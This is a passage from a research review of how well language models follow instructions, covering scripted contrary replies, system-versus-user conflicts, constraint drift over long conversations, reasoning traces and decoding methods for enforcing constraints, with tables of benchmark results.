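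The scripts had 12 lengths, from 1 to 50 replies. At each length, each of 13 models answered 35 sets of questions per instruction. Five of the 16 instructions required a fixed output such as "USA". Eight set a task, such as translating each question into Russian when the scripted replies translate it into French. The other three were used in a follow-up with fewer models. The table shows the average compliance rate of eight models over all lengths, and the shortest script at which compliance was 50% or lower.

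| Model | Fixed outputs | Scripted replies needed | Tasks | Scripted replies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | more than 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

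Across all 13 models, the mean was 27% for fixed outputs and 43% for tasks. Both means would be lower if averaged over every length from 1 to 50, because half of the scripts had eight replies or fewer.

General ability does not explain why models differed on fixed outputs, since their results did not correlate significantly with either of two standard benchmarks. Camassa and Shiller also have no firm explanation for Llama's resistance. Distance from the instruction can't be the main cause of failure, because several models stopped following it after one or two replies of a single word or short phrase, when it was still only a few lines back.

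A calculation with invented numbers shows why the change can be so abrupt. Suppose the instruction makes "USA" 1,000 times as likely as "EU", and each scripted "EU" divides that ratio by five. "USA" is still ahead by 1.6 to 1 after four replies, but "EU" is ahead by about 3 to 1 after five. With greedy decoding, which the main experiments used, the model's answer switches completely from "USA" to "EU" between the fourth and fifth replies. A pattern whose strength multiplies with each reply would produce this kind of abrupt switch, and a pattern that adds less with each reply would produce a later one.

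### What makes the pattern weaker

Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-output instructions 87% of the time when the required text agreed with its trained values or the facts, as with "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round". It followed them 6% of the time when the text conflicted with either, as with "I hate being helpful" or "The earth is flat". The difference between the two rates was 28 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 for GPT-5.2 and at most 11 for any other model.

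Camassa and Shiller conclude that models resist the pattern longer when the instruction agrees with their training. But the result could also reflect an aversion to false or hostile text, because the scripted pattern was false or hostile whenever the instruction was true or friendly, and vice versa. A model that just avoids writing "The earth is flat" would score high when the instruction is true and low when it is false, regardless of how well it follows instructions in general. The effect also varied widely between models when they had to express a liking or dislike of being helpful within full answers. Opus followed the friendly instruction more often by 1 point and GPT-5.2 by 48, while Kimi K2 followed the unfriendly one more often by 51.

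Models might follow instructions to perform a task more reliably than instructions to give a fixed output, either because the model has to engage with the question or because the replies vary from turn to turn. The follow-up tested these two explanations separately. In one condition, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities" in one word, while the scripted replies all read "economics". In the other, it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a random animal or a random geographical topic, while the scripted replies were about the other subject.

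| Instruction | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question in one word | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write about a random animal | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Write about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Average of the eight tasks | 38% | 57% | 70% |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, engaging with the question helped little and varied output helped a lot. Llama showed the reverse and did best on one-word answers. Camassa and Shiller set Llama aside as too close to perfect to show a difference, but Llama's 51% and 73% are not close to perfect. Varied output therefore explains the results well for Gemma and GPT-5.2 but poorly for Llama.

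A plausible mechanism involves *induction heads*, attention components that match the current text to an earlier occurrence and make whatever came next there more likely to appear again. They can copy "EU" after fifty identical replies, but fifty different sentences about rivers give them no exact text to repeat. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested a similar conflict by giving models worked examples that all had the same answer, then a question with a different one. OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters strongly tended to repeat the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter version more often did the underlying task, though it could suddenly lose this ability during training.

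Reasoning before the answer also helped in both models that Camassa and Shiller tested with and without it. GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% on tasks and from 17% to 64% on fixed outputs. (The main results give 10% for the same model without reasoning, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Hermes-4 70B rose from 4% to 60% on tasks and from 2% to 68% on fixed outputs.

Part of the resistance comes from post-training. Camassa and Shiller compared three stages of OLMo 3.1 32B and found that preference training raised its average on tasks from 4% to 22%, while a later round of reinforcement learning did not raise it further.

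### Models' predictions of themselves

Camassa and Shiller also interrupted the fixed-output conversations just before the last question and asked each model whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time. This is limited evidence of self-knowledge, because the models followed the pattern in about 73% of these trials, so always predicting the pattern would have been nearly as accurate.

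Most models came close to doing that. On average, they predicted they would follow the instruction in 14.3% of trials and followed it in 26.8%. Llama 3.3 70B predicted it would follow the instruction in 13.8% of trials but did so in 93.1%.

Asking for a prediction also changed what some models did next. GPT-5.2's compliance rose from 10% to 33%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 41% to 14%. The question may strengthen the effect of the instruction on one model and the effect of the pattern on another. Asking a model in the same conversation is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether it will follow an instruction.

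### Is continuing the pattern a mistake?

A user who gets "EU" eight times and continues without complaining may seem to have accepted it. People often revise instructions implicitly. For example, someone who says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left probably no longer wants tea.

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested whether a model treats later usage as evidence about an earlier instruction. They told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and had it complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray…". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and cut that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. Adding one sentence between the instruction and the completion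 that used "mouse" in its normal sense made "mouse" more probable than "letter" again. Without the redefinition, the same kind of sentence had almost no effect. The model seems to have combined the usage with the instruction, though this result comes from a single model and a very artificial instruction.

Reasoning traces show that models sometimes interpret the pattern as a sign that the user has changed their mind. In one of Camassa and Shiller's trials, Hermes-4 70B had to translate a question into Russian after 43 scripted translations into French. It reasoned that the user might have intended French and that the original instruction was a mistake, then answered in French. That answer is defensible as a guess about what the user wanted. The same model's answer in the "USA" trial is not, because it reasoned that its response should be "USA" and then wrote "EU".

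There are also reasons not to take the user's silence as consent: the instruction covered every question in the conversation, the wrong replies appeared to come from the model, and a person who keeps getting "EU" may have given up complaining.

Camassa and Shiller tested whether models continue the pattern only because the user seems to accept it. In a new version of the instruction, they told the model that the user had scripted the earlier replies, that the scripting would stop at some point, and that the model should take care to give the requested answer. If the user's apparent acceptance is the only cause, this explanation should stop models from continuing the pattern. They tested six models with the "USA" instruction, using randomly sampled rather than greedy answers.

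| Model | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

Five models improved, but Llama got so much worse that the average gain was only 8 points and not statistically significant. Camassa and Shiller attribute Llama's fall to noise, which is hard to accept because each figure combines 15 trials at every script length they used. The gains are also hard to interpret, because the new version both explained the script and repeated the instruction.

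Even so, three of the six models followed the instruction less than half the time when they had every reason to know what the user wanted. Most of their pattern-following was clearly an error. The two Gemma models improved enough that misreading the user may explain much of their failure. How a prompt presents earlier text also matters in other settings. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that examples of bad behaviour influenced a model mainly when the prompt presented them as something to continue.

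### When two instructions conflict

A developer's instruction in the system message can conflict with the user's request. OpenAI's 2024 *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, gives the developer's instruction priority. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models from 2024 followed this priority with simple formatting rules.

They took 100 tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, and added two contradictory rules to each. For example, the system message might require at least 10 sentences and the user message fewer than 5. The other pairs were English against French, capitals against lowercase, over 300 words against under 50, including two keywords against omitting them, and using "like" at least five times against less than twice. They also swapped the rules in each pair so that each was tested in the system message. The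 table gives the results for the short version of the prompts.

| Model | Follows a single rule, no conflict | Follows the system message's rule | The same, with "You must always follow this constraint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
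| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

These models could follow the rules, but placing a rule in the system message gave it very little priority. Longer, more realistic prompts changed individual figures but not that result.

Models also favoured some rules over their opposites, regardless of where the rules appeared. All six favoured lowercase over capitals, more sentences over fewer, and leaving the keywords out over including them. Default probability would predict at least two of these preferences, because ordinary text is mostly lowercase and a blog post has no particular reason to contain "awesome". It predicts preferences about word count less well, since Qwen strongly favoured the short limit and Llama 3.1 8B the long one.

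Geng and colleagues then moved both rules into the user message and attributed them to sources of different standing. In one version, one rule came from a CEO and the other from an intern. In another, one came from a paper in *Nature* and the other from a personal blog. In a third, 90% of experts supported one rule and a minority supported the other. The table gives the share of replies that followed the higher-ranking rule among those that followed exactly one.

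| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues take this as evidence that models have absorbed social hierarchies from their training text, and that these hierarchies influence them more than the system message does. Every social framing does beat the system message in the table. But each rule appeared with each status equally often, so a model that ignored status should score about 50%. Qwen followed the CEO's rule barely more often than that, and Claude followed the intern's rule more often than the CEO's. Only the majority framing scored clearly above 50% in all three models, and even this effect varied with the order of the rules. In the 2025 preprint,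 Geng and colleagues report that Claude followed the majority's rule 75.6% of the time with the rules in one order and 30.8% in the other.

Most of Qwen's rise from 14.4% to 54.0% therefore comes from removing a disadvantage of the system message. The disadvantage may be that the system message comes before the user's, so a model that tends to follow the latest message will tend to follow the user's.

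### Position or authority

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated the two by sending identical instructions in different places. They had Claude Opus 5 agents write 1,080 scenarios, such as one where several instructions require different capitalisation styles for the same field name. They tested 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, running the Qwen models both with and without reasoning, and scored almost 1.9 million replies.

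When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first 72 to 95% of the time, compared with only 23 to 63% when the instructions were in separate messages. Order can therefore have opposite effects depending on whether the instructions share a message, so a test that puts both in one prompt is weak evidence of how a model handles a conflict between a developer and a user. Position had a strong effect here, whereas Vasileva found almost none when constraints were compatible.

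Putting a policy in the system role gave it little protection from later contradictory text. Laddha and colleagues placed a developer's policy at the start of the conversation, either in the real system message or in user text labelled with its source. In tasks about choosing a tool or a file, every model followed the policy less often, by 6 to 49 points, when it was in the real system message (or, for gpt-oss, the equivalent developer message) than when it was in labelled user text. With the policy in the system message, all the Qwen models followed the later lines instead in most conflicts. The gpt-oss models, which were trained to rank system and developer messages above the user's, followed the policy in most of the conflicts they resolved.

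Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found an even wider range of compliance with the system message among eight models. On 41 pairs of conflicting rules about format, wording and style, compliance ranged from 10% in Llama 3.1 8B to 96% in the best model, although every model followed the rules at least 94% of the time without a conflict. As a control, they also put both rules in the user message. Moving a rule from the front of the user message to the system message raised its success rate by 45 points in Gemma 4 31B and lowered it by 29 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The near-total failure that Geng and colleagues reported therefore no longer occurs in every model, and training can evidently fix much of it.

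Contradictory text doesn't always make a model less likely to follow an instruction. McMillan's coding agent followed its rule equally often whether or not another file contradicted the rule. That agent was a newer model than the ones Geng and colleagues tested, and its two instructions were in files rather than in competing messages, so several differences could explain the result.

Models rarely point out the contradiction. Laddha and colleagues searched automatically for phrases that mentioned or hedged about a conflict, and found them in at most 2.9% of the replies they scored in two-way conflicts. But models can often detect a contradiction when asked. *ConInstruct*, by He, Zhang and colleagues, added contradictory constraints to single user messages, such as "exactly five sentences" and "at least 10 sentences". Asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored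 87.3% on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. When it received the instruction as a request, it told the user about the conflict in 45% of cases, the highest rate of any model tested. GPT-4o failed to mention any conflict in 97.5% of cases that had one or two.

### A constraint from fifty turns ago

An instruction can also lose its effect when nothing openly contradicts it. For *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, in which a user with a given job and interests asks questions over the course of a day. They took the constraints from real chats, among them "Don't use any pronouns" and "All responses must be snarky". They removed constraints that models tend to satisfy without being told, so a high score can't just reflect what models do by default. A judge model, which was right about 94% of the time in a separate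 check, decided whether each reply met every constraint in force at that point.

According to the paper's summary, accuracy drops by more than 11% even with a single constraint. For most models the drop is considerably larger. The table shows the drop between the first and last turns for 11 models, in percentage points.

| How the user introduces constraints | Average drop | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
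| One at the start | 26.1 | 4.5 | 54.5 |
| Three at the start | 37.5 | 16.5 | 62.0 |
| One, replaced every 10 turns | 22.7 | 7.5 | 45.5 |
| One, with another after 10 turns and a third after 20 | 65.4 | 40.0 | 93.5 |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27.2 | 9.0 | 48.0 |

Part of the 65.4-point drop comes from the number of constraints, which rises from one to three during those conversations. But as soon as the third constraint was added, accuracy fell below that of conversations that had three from the start. Constraints therefore seem harder to follow when they are added gradually than when they are given together.

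Some of the decline may well have a simpler cause. When a conversation outgrew the model's context window, the software dropped the oldest turns, which could include the instruction. Conversations with gpt-oss-120B averaged 95,000 tokens in the single-constraint test, so some of them may have lost the instruction this way. This can't explain all of the decline, because gpt-oss-120B still lost 41 points in the random mixture, where every active constraint was at most 15 turns old.

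Replacing a constraint brought accuracy back to its first-turn level, even late in the conversation, so a long history evidently doesn't stop a model from following a new instruction. But accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had after the first turn, possibly because the conversation still contained ten replies written under the old constraint, forming a pattern that contradicted the new one.

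The same thing can happen without any replacement, because each response that breaks the instruction stays in the conversation as a contrary example, like the bulleted lists in Gamage's tests. Drift over a long conversation could be the same conflict that Camassa and Shiller studied, except that the model writes the contrary examples itself. The results of Canaverde and colleagues can't separate the effect of these examples from the effect of distance.

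Models carry over too much from their own replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced each earlier model reply in real conversations with a one-sentence summary. The new answers were often as good as those written with the full history, and sometimes better. In one conversation, a user who had received code for plotting data with UMAP asked for t-SNE instead. When the model could see its old reply, it copied a UMAP setting and introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. The study measured general quality rather than compliance with constraints, so it leaves open whether summaries would also keep a model snarky for 50 turns.

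Models sometimes violate instructions they have not forgotten. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), models developed a proposal over six turns while the user either said "Continue" or pressed for changes such as more novelty. The researchers also asked the models to restate the original constraints. They use the term "knows but violates" for cases where a model restates the constraints accurately but breaks them anyway. Similarly, a model may define a rhyme scheme and then fail to produce it.

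Accuracy can also fall sharply without any forgetting when constraints accumulate. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), accuracy fell over ten turns from 93% to 40% for gpt-oss-120B and from 72% to 6% for Qwen3-8B. If each turn added one constraint and failures were independent, the first-turn rates alone would give 48% and 4% by the tenth turn, and forgetting would explain little of the decline. The single-constraint results of Canaverde and colleagues are better evidence of drift because only the conversation gets longer.

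At least some of that drift reflects how models are trained. *DIAL* (2026), which trains models to follow an instruction to an adjustable degree, gave an instruction once and then made nine more requests in the same conversation. A version trained only on single replies scored 0.75 by the tenth turn. A second version, trained the same way except that one to four unrelated turns preceded half of the training requests, scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation.

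## Whether reasoning first helps

Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, a working text that comes before the answer. A model can use the trace to draft and check its answer, which should help when the user wants fewer than 100 words and no commas. A user may also want the trace itself to be short or in French. A trace can improve the answer without following any instructions about its own form, so researchers have to test the answer and the trace separately.

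### Telling a model to think first

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the answers models gave directly with those they gave when told to think step by step about the constraints first. The models ranged from a Llama with 1 billion parameters to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They were tested on two benchmarks, IFEval and ComplexBench. IFEval has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions whose constraints can depend on one another, and an answer that fails one constraint also fails any that depend on it. The score on both is the share of constraints that the answer satisfies.

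Reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench. The table gives IFEval scores for six of these models, along with two of the remedies Li and colleagues tried.

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Reasoning, then a review | Classifier decides whether to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 65.1% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 83.2% |
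| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 55.6% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 88.3% | 84.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 90.4% |

The largest losses came from models not specially trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 0.4 points on IFEval and 0.8 on ComplexBench with its built-in reasoning on. The paper is therefore strong evidence against asking an ordinary chat model to think aloud, but much weaker evidence against built-in reasoning.

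Li and colleagues also read the answers that reasoning had changed. Reasoning had helped models write valid JSON or use the letter *q* six times. It had hurt when a model planned the content and overlooked a word limit, or made a well-meant addition, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. In one case where reasoning helped, the user asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to repeat the request and then suggest a name for a fashion company. The model repeated the request only when it reasoned first. An answer can still differ from the reasoning before it, as in this case, where the trace settled on "Cipher" but the answer proposed "Thread".

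To explain the losses, the researchers measured *constraint attention*. At each step, a model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If *C* is the set of prompt tokens that state constraints, *A* the set of answer tokens and *a* the weight, averaged over a layer's attention heads, then the layer's constraint attention is

*β = average over t in A and j in C of a(t, j)*

This value was usually lower after reasoning, and on average it fell further when reasoning had made the answer worse. The measurements shown come from two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

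Some fall in attention to the instruction is nearly inevitable, though, because a trace adds many tokens that compete for the same total weight. If the trace restates "no commas", the model can also attend to that copy, which the measure ignores. The larger fall in the bad cases is better evidence. But if diluted attention were the main cause, longer traces should do more harm, and Li and colleagues found almost no relation between a trace's length and its effect.

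Li and colleagues tried four remedies. Adding corrected examples to the prompt often lowered scores, and Llama 3.1 70B's IFEval score fell to 44.5%. Letting the model decide whether to reason helped a little, but models chose reasoning too often. Having the model review its answer worked well on IFEval but lowered most scores on ComplexBench. Li and colleagues favour the fourth remedy, a separate classifier that predicts for each prompt whether reasoning will help. It beat constant reasoning almost everywhere, but 10 of the 13 models with listed IFEval scores still did worse with it than with no reasoning.

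### The same model with and without its trace

Newer experiments compare the same model with its built-in reasoning on and off, and several find large gains from reasoning. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) made DeepSeek-R1 skip its reasoning by inserting an empty trace. The IFEval score was 89.65% either way, but the ComplexBench score rose from 78.6% without reasoning to 86.2% with it. Part of that gap may arise because DeepSeek-R1 normally reasons first and does poorly when forced to skip that step.

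*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used harder constraints, such as putting a keyword at an exact position. Its conversations have 4 to 10 user turns and up to three constraints on the final reply. Reasoning raised joint compliance from 16.0% to 28.0% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and from 22.3% to 37.6% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Without reasoning, going from 4 to 27 billion parameters added only about 7 points. Reasoning also increased Qwen3.5's output from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000.

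The kind of constraint explains much of the disagreement between these results. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval on five sizes of Qwen3. Reasoning lowered the share of fully compliant answers by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10 to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. Compliance tended to rise for constraints on word count, letter frequency or the number of highlighted sections. It fell for writing in capitals, avoiding commas, ending with a set phrase and keeping to one language.

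Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the contrast within Qwen3 is weak evidence. But the same pattern appeared in four Tencent Hunyuan models, where reasoning raised compliance with the first group by 10.6 to 20.1 points and lowered compliance with the second by 5.3 to 9.6.

Counting and arranging are easier with a draft, whereas any token in the final text can break a ban on commas. Answer length also matters, because reasoning sometimes made answers longer. Qwen3's loss on the second group shrank from 8.5 points to about 2 when only pairs of answers of similar length were compared. That comparison leaves out the pairs whose length changed most, so it can't show exactly how much of the loss was due to length.

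A draft also helps only if the model detects the errors in it. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to draft an answer in its reasoning trace, check it against the constraints and revise it. Compliance on single-constraint prompts rose from 85% to 96% for the three constraint types in the training data. For other types it went from 93% to 91%, which could be chance. Of 631 first drafts that broke a constraint, the model flagged and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions succeeded, so it repaired about 11% of the faulty drafts.

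Reasoning also seems to help when an instruction conflicts with something else. It helped when earlier replies contradicted the instruction, and *Inverse IFEval* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models did better with reasoning on instructions that go against the conventions of their training. But reasoning made Qwen3 worse at writing without commas, which also goes against a model's habits. This may be because a model can decide how to handle a conflict before it starts its answer, but has to avoid commas throughout the answer.

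Newer models don't all benefit from reasoning first. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning on character-manipulation tasks when the prompt contained one example. For Gemma 4 31B, reasoning made almost no difference on four tasks that the model had nearly mastered. Reasoning models can, however, be trained to follow instructions better. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) did this through further reinforcement learning while preserving the models' reasoning performance.

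### Instructions about the trace

Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, tested whether models follow instructions about the trace itself. They paired 300 maths, science and common-sense questions with one of six instructions:

- reason only in a given language
- stay under a word limit
- end the reasoning with a set disclaimer
- put the reasoning in JSON
- write it entirely in capitals
- use no commas

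The researchers set the word limit so that about 20% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning traces would meet it without any instruction. For comparison, they also had the models reason in the visible answer under the same instructions, so the two conditions differed only in where the reasoning appeared.

Averaged over six open models, compliance was 15.6% in the trace and 57.3% in the answer. The best model, Qwen3-235B, reached 25.0% and 78.7%. No model wrote its trace in JSON or entirely in capitals. The language instruction was the easiest to follow, and DeepSeek-R1 followed it every time. Less common languages may be harder, since *x1* (2026) reports Swahili compliance of only 26.4% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 64.0% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

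When Kwon and colleagues told three models which tags enclose their reasoning, compliance hardly changed. This suggests that the models probably don't fail mainly because they are unsure which part of their output counts as reasoning.

Trace compliance was lower on harder questions. Across five question sources, from school arithmetic to competition maths, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its trace compliance averaged 0.78. Each correlation is based on only five data points, and for some models it is partly explained by longer traces on hard problems. After adjusting for length, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B but stayed at 0.99 for GPT-OSS-20B.

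When the researchers told a model that its trace had broken the instruction and let it try again, compliance rose by an average of 16.6 points but stayed below 45% for every model. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 238 corrected traces raised its compliance from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. With another 715 traces, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

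Models also have trouble leaving reasoning out. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, switched off built-in reasoning and looked for reasoning in the visible reply. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Across five models, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of answer-only replies from almost none to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. So when an experiment switches reasoning off, the model may just be reasoning in its visible reply instead.

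### Does training leave the trace free?

Kwon and colleagues suggest that the gap between trace and answer comes from how developers train reasoning models. Much of that training is reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. A trace in capitals earns the same reward as one in ordinary prose if both lead to the right answer, so this training does not teach the model to apply the user's instructions to its trace. Instruction tuning, however, has taught it to control the form of its answers. The trace's usual style is so probable by default that an instruction in the prompt is too weak to change it.

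If this is right, training on the form of the trace should greatly improve compliance. Yakovleva and colleagues provide the closest test. They sampled a trace, found the first violation of the instruction, replaced it with a correction that averaged fewer than two tokens, and let the model continue from there. They repeated this until the trace complied, then trained the model to produce the corrections. They also tried ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded compliant traces. The table shows trace compliance for Qwen3-32B on the ReasonIF test.

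| Instruction | Before training | Reward for compliance | Training on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals only | 0% | 38% | 96% |
| JSON | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Given language | 44% | 100% | 99% |
| Word limit | 0% | 65% | 99% |
| No commas | 26% | 97% | 99% |
| Closing disclaimer | 7% | 77% | 94% |
| Overall | 13% | 64% | 97% |

The same corrections raised compliance from 8% to 96% in Nemotron, a model from another family. The low scores in ReasonIF therefore don't reflect a fixed limit on what models can do in a trace. The skill also partly carried over to three new instructions, such as comparing two approaches before choosing one. Compliance with these rose from 2% to 34%, and to 68% when the researchers used a fixed set of corrections instead of updating them during training.

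This supports the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because training can fix a failure whatever its cause. The middle column also suggests that a missing reward is only part of the problem. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that sometimes occurs, so it has nothing to reward if a model never writes a trace in JSON. In Nemotron, rewarding compliance raised the overall rate only from 8% to 13%.

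The explanation also assumes that the form of a trace does not affect whether the answer is right. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports that controlling the language of the reasoning lowers accuracy. If so, rewarding correct answers indirectly favours whichever language and style work best. Yakovleva and colleagues found little loss on olympiad maths problems after training on corrections (59%, compared with 61% before), but they removed the trace instructions for that test. Their result shows that the model kept its mathematical skill, but not whether it solves as many problems when it has to reason in capitals.

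A more direct test would measure trace compliance in one model before and after the stage of training that rewards correct answers, then repeat that stage with an added reward for following instructions in the trace. If the explanation is right, compliance should stay low or fall in the first run and rise in the second, at least for instructions the model sometimes follows already. If the model ignored instructions in its traces just as often before either run, the cause would be earlier in training, perhaps in example traces that all had the same style. If the second run produced compliant traces but fewer correct answers, the ordinary reward must have been discouraging compliance.

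## Enforcing a property by means other than the prompt

If a user asks for 50 words and gets 47, a program can count the words and make the model try again until a text has exactly 50, without the user rewording the request. In principle, this method can enforce any property a program can check, but the number of attempts depends on how often the model produces the property anyway, and the program enforces only what its checker tests.

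### The cost of trying again

Let *p(x)* be the probability that the model writes the text *x* in response to its prompt. Let *φ(x)* be the checker's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Ideally, the model would keep all its habits except that it never wrote a failing text. The probability of each text would then be

*π(x) = p(x)φ(x) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x)φ(x)*

The sum covers every possible text, so *Z* is the probability that an unsteered output passes. Dividing by *Z* makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. A passing text that was twice as likely as another is still twice as likely, so the target distribution differs from the model's original one only as much as enforcing the property requires.

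*Rejection sampling* reaches the target by drawing complete texts until one passes. If each text passes with probability *Z*, this takes 1/*Z* tries on average. When *Z* is 0.58, the average is 1.7 tries, and the first eight all fail in about one request in a thousand. When *Z* is 0.001, the average is 1,000 tries, and the first eight include a passing text less than 1% of the time. A good prompt therefore reduces the number of tries. For example, the countdown that raised GPT-4.1's rate of exact word counts from 1.9% to 94.2% cut the average from 53 tries to about 1.1.

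Rejection sampling takes more tries than an average pass rate suggests, because some requests are much harder than others. McCurdy and colleagues tested it on Qwen2 0.5B, a model small enough to run on a phone. On single turns from the language lessons, the model used the requested construction 36% of the time with one try, 82% with eight and 91% with 32. If every request had the same 36% pass rate, eight tries would have succeeded 97% of the time and 32 tries almost always. In a harder test with up to six constructions per reply, the model passed every check in 4% of cases with one try and 37% with 32, compared with the 74% that equal pass rates would have given.

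### Blocking tokens that break the rule

Software can apply some checks while the model is still generating text. To ban a word, it can set the probability of any token that would complete the word to zero and rescale the others. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes this method as widely deployed, including in OpenAI's API. It is common for formats such as JSON, where a program can determine at each step which characters may come next.

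Blocking tokens can guarantee that a banned word never appears, which no prompt can do. But it distorts the text, because it acts only when the forbidden token is about to appear. Suppose a model must describe Jupiter without naming it. It begins "The largest planet is" 90% of the time and continues with "Jupiter" in 99% of those cases. Otherwise it begins "The fifth planet from the Sun" and never uses the word. With the token blocked, the model still chooses the first opening 90% of the time, and then has to name the wrong planet or finish the sentence awkwardly. Under the ideal target *π*, that opening would appear only about 8% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1) ≈ 0.08.

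Restricting the model to allowed tokens at each step also doesn't guarantee that the whole text is valid. If the model reaches its length limit before closing the last bracket, the JSON is invalid even though every token was allowed.

### Steering several drafts at once

*Sequential Monte Carlo* is a compromise between blocking single tokens and discarding complete texts. It develops several drafts in parallel and moves effort towards the promising ones:

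1. Extend every draft by one token, drawn from the model's own probabilities.
2. Score each unfinished draft with a quick, rough check, and multiply its weight accordingly.
3. If a few drafts hold most of the weight, resample. Copy drafts in proportion to their weights, drop some of the weak ones, and give all the survivors equal weight.
4. When a draft is finished, run the full check. A draft that fails gets a weight of zero.

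At the end, McCurdy and colleagues keep the draft with the highest weight. When the required property is "enjoy" with a verb in *-ing*, their quick check only looks for the word "enjoy". The full check analyses the grammar of the finished text and rejects "I enjoy music" because it has no verb in *-ing*.

Suppose there are four drafts, "I enjoy", "I like", "My hobby is" and "Music is", and the quick check gives the first a weight of 1 and the others 0.1. The first draft then holds 1/1.3, or 77%, of the total. The software measures how evenly the weight is spread with

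*(Σw)² / (M Σw²) = 1.3² / (4 × 1.03) ≈ 0.41*

where *M* is the number of drafts. The value is 1 when all weights are equal, and the software resamples when it drops below 0.5. After resampling, about three of the four drafts will begin "I enjoy". They can then diverge into "I enjoy swimming", "I enjoy music" and so on.

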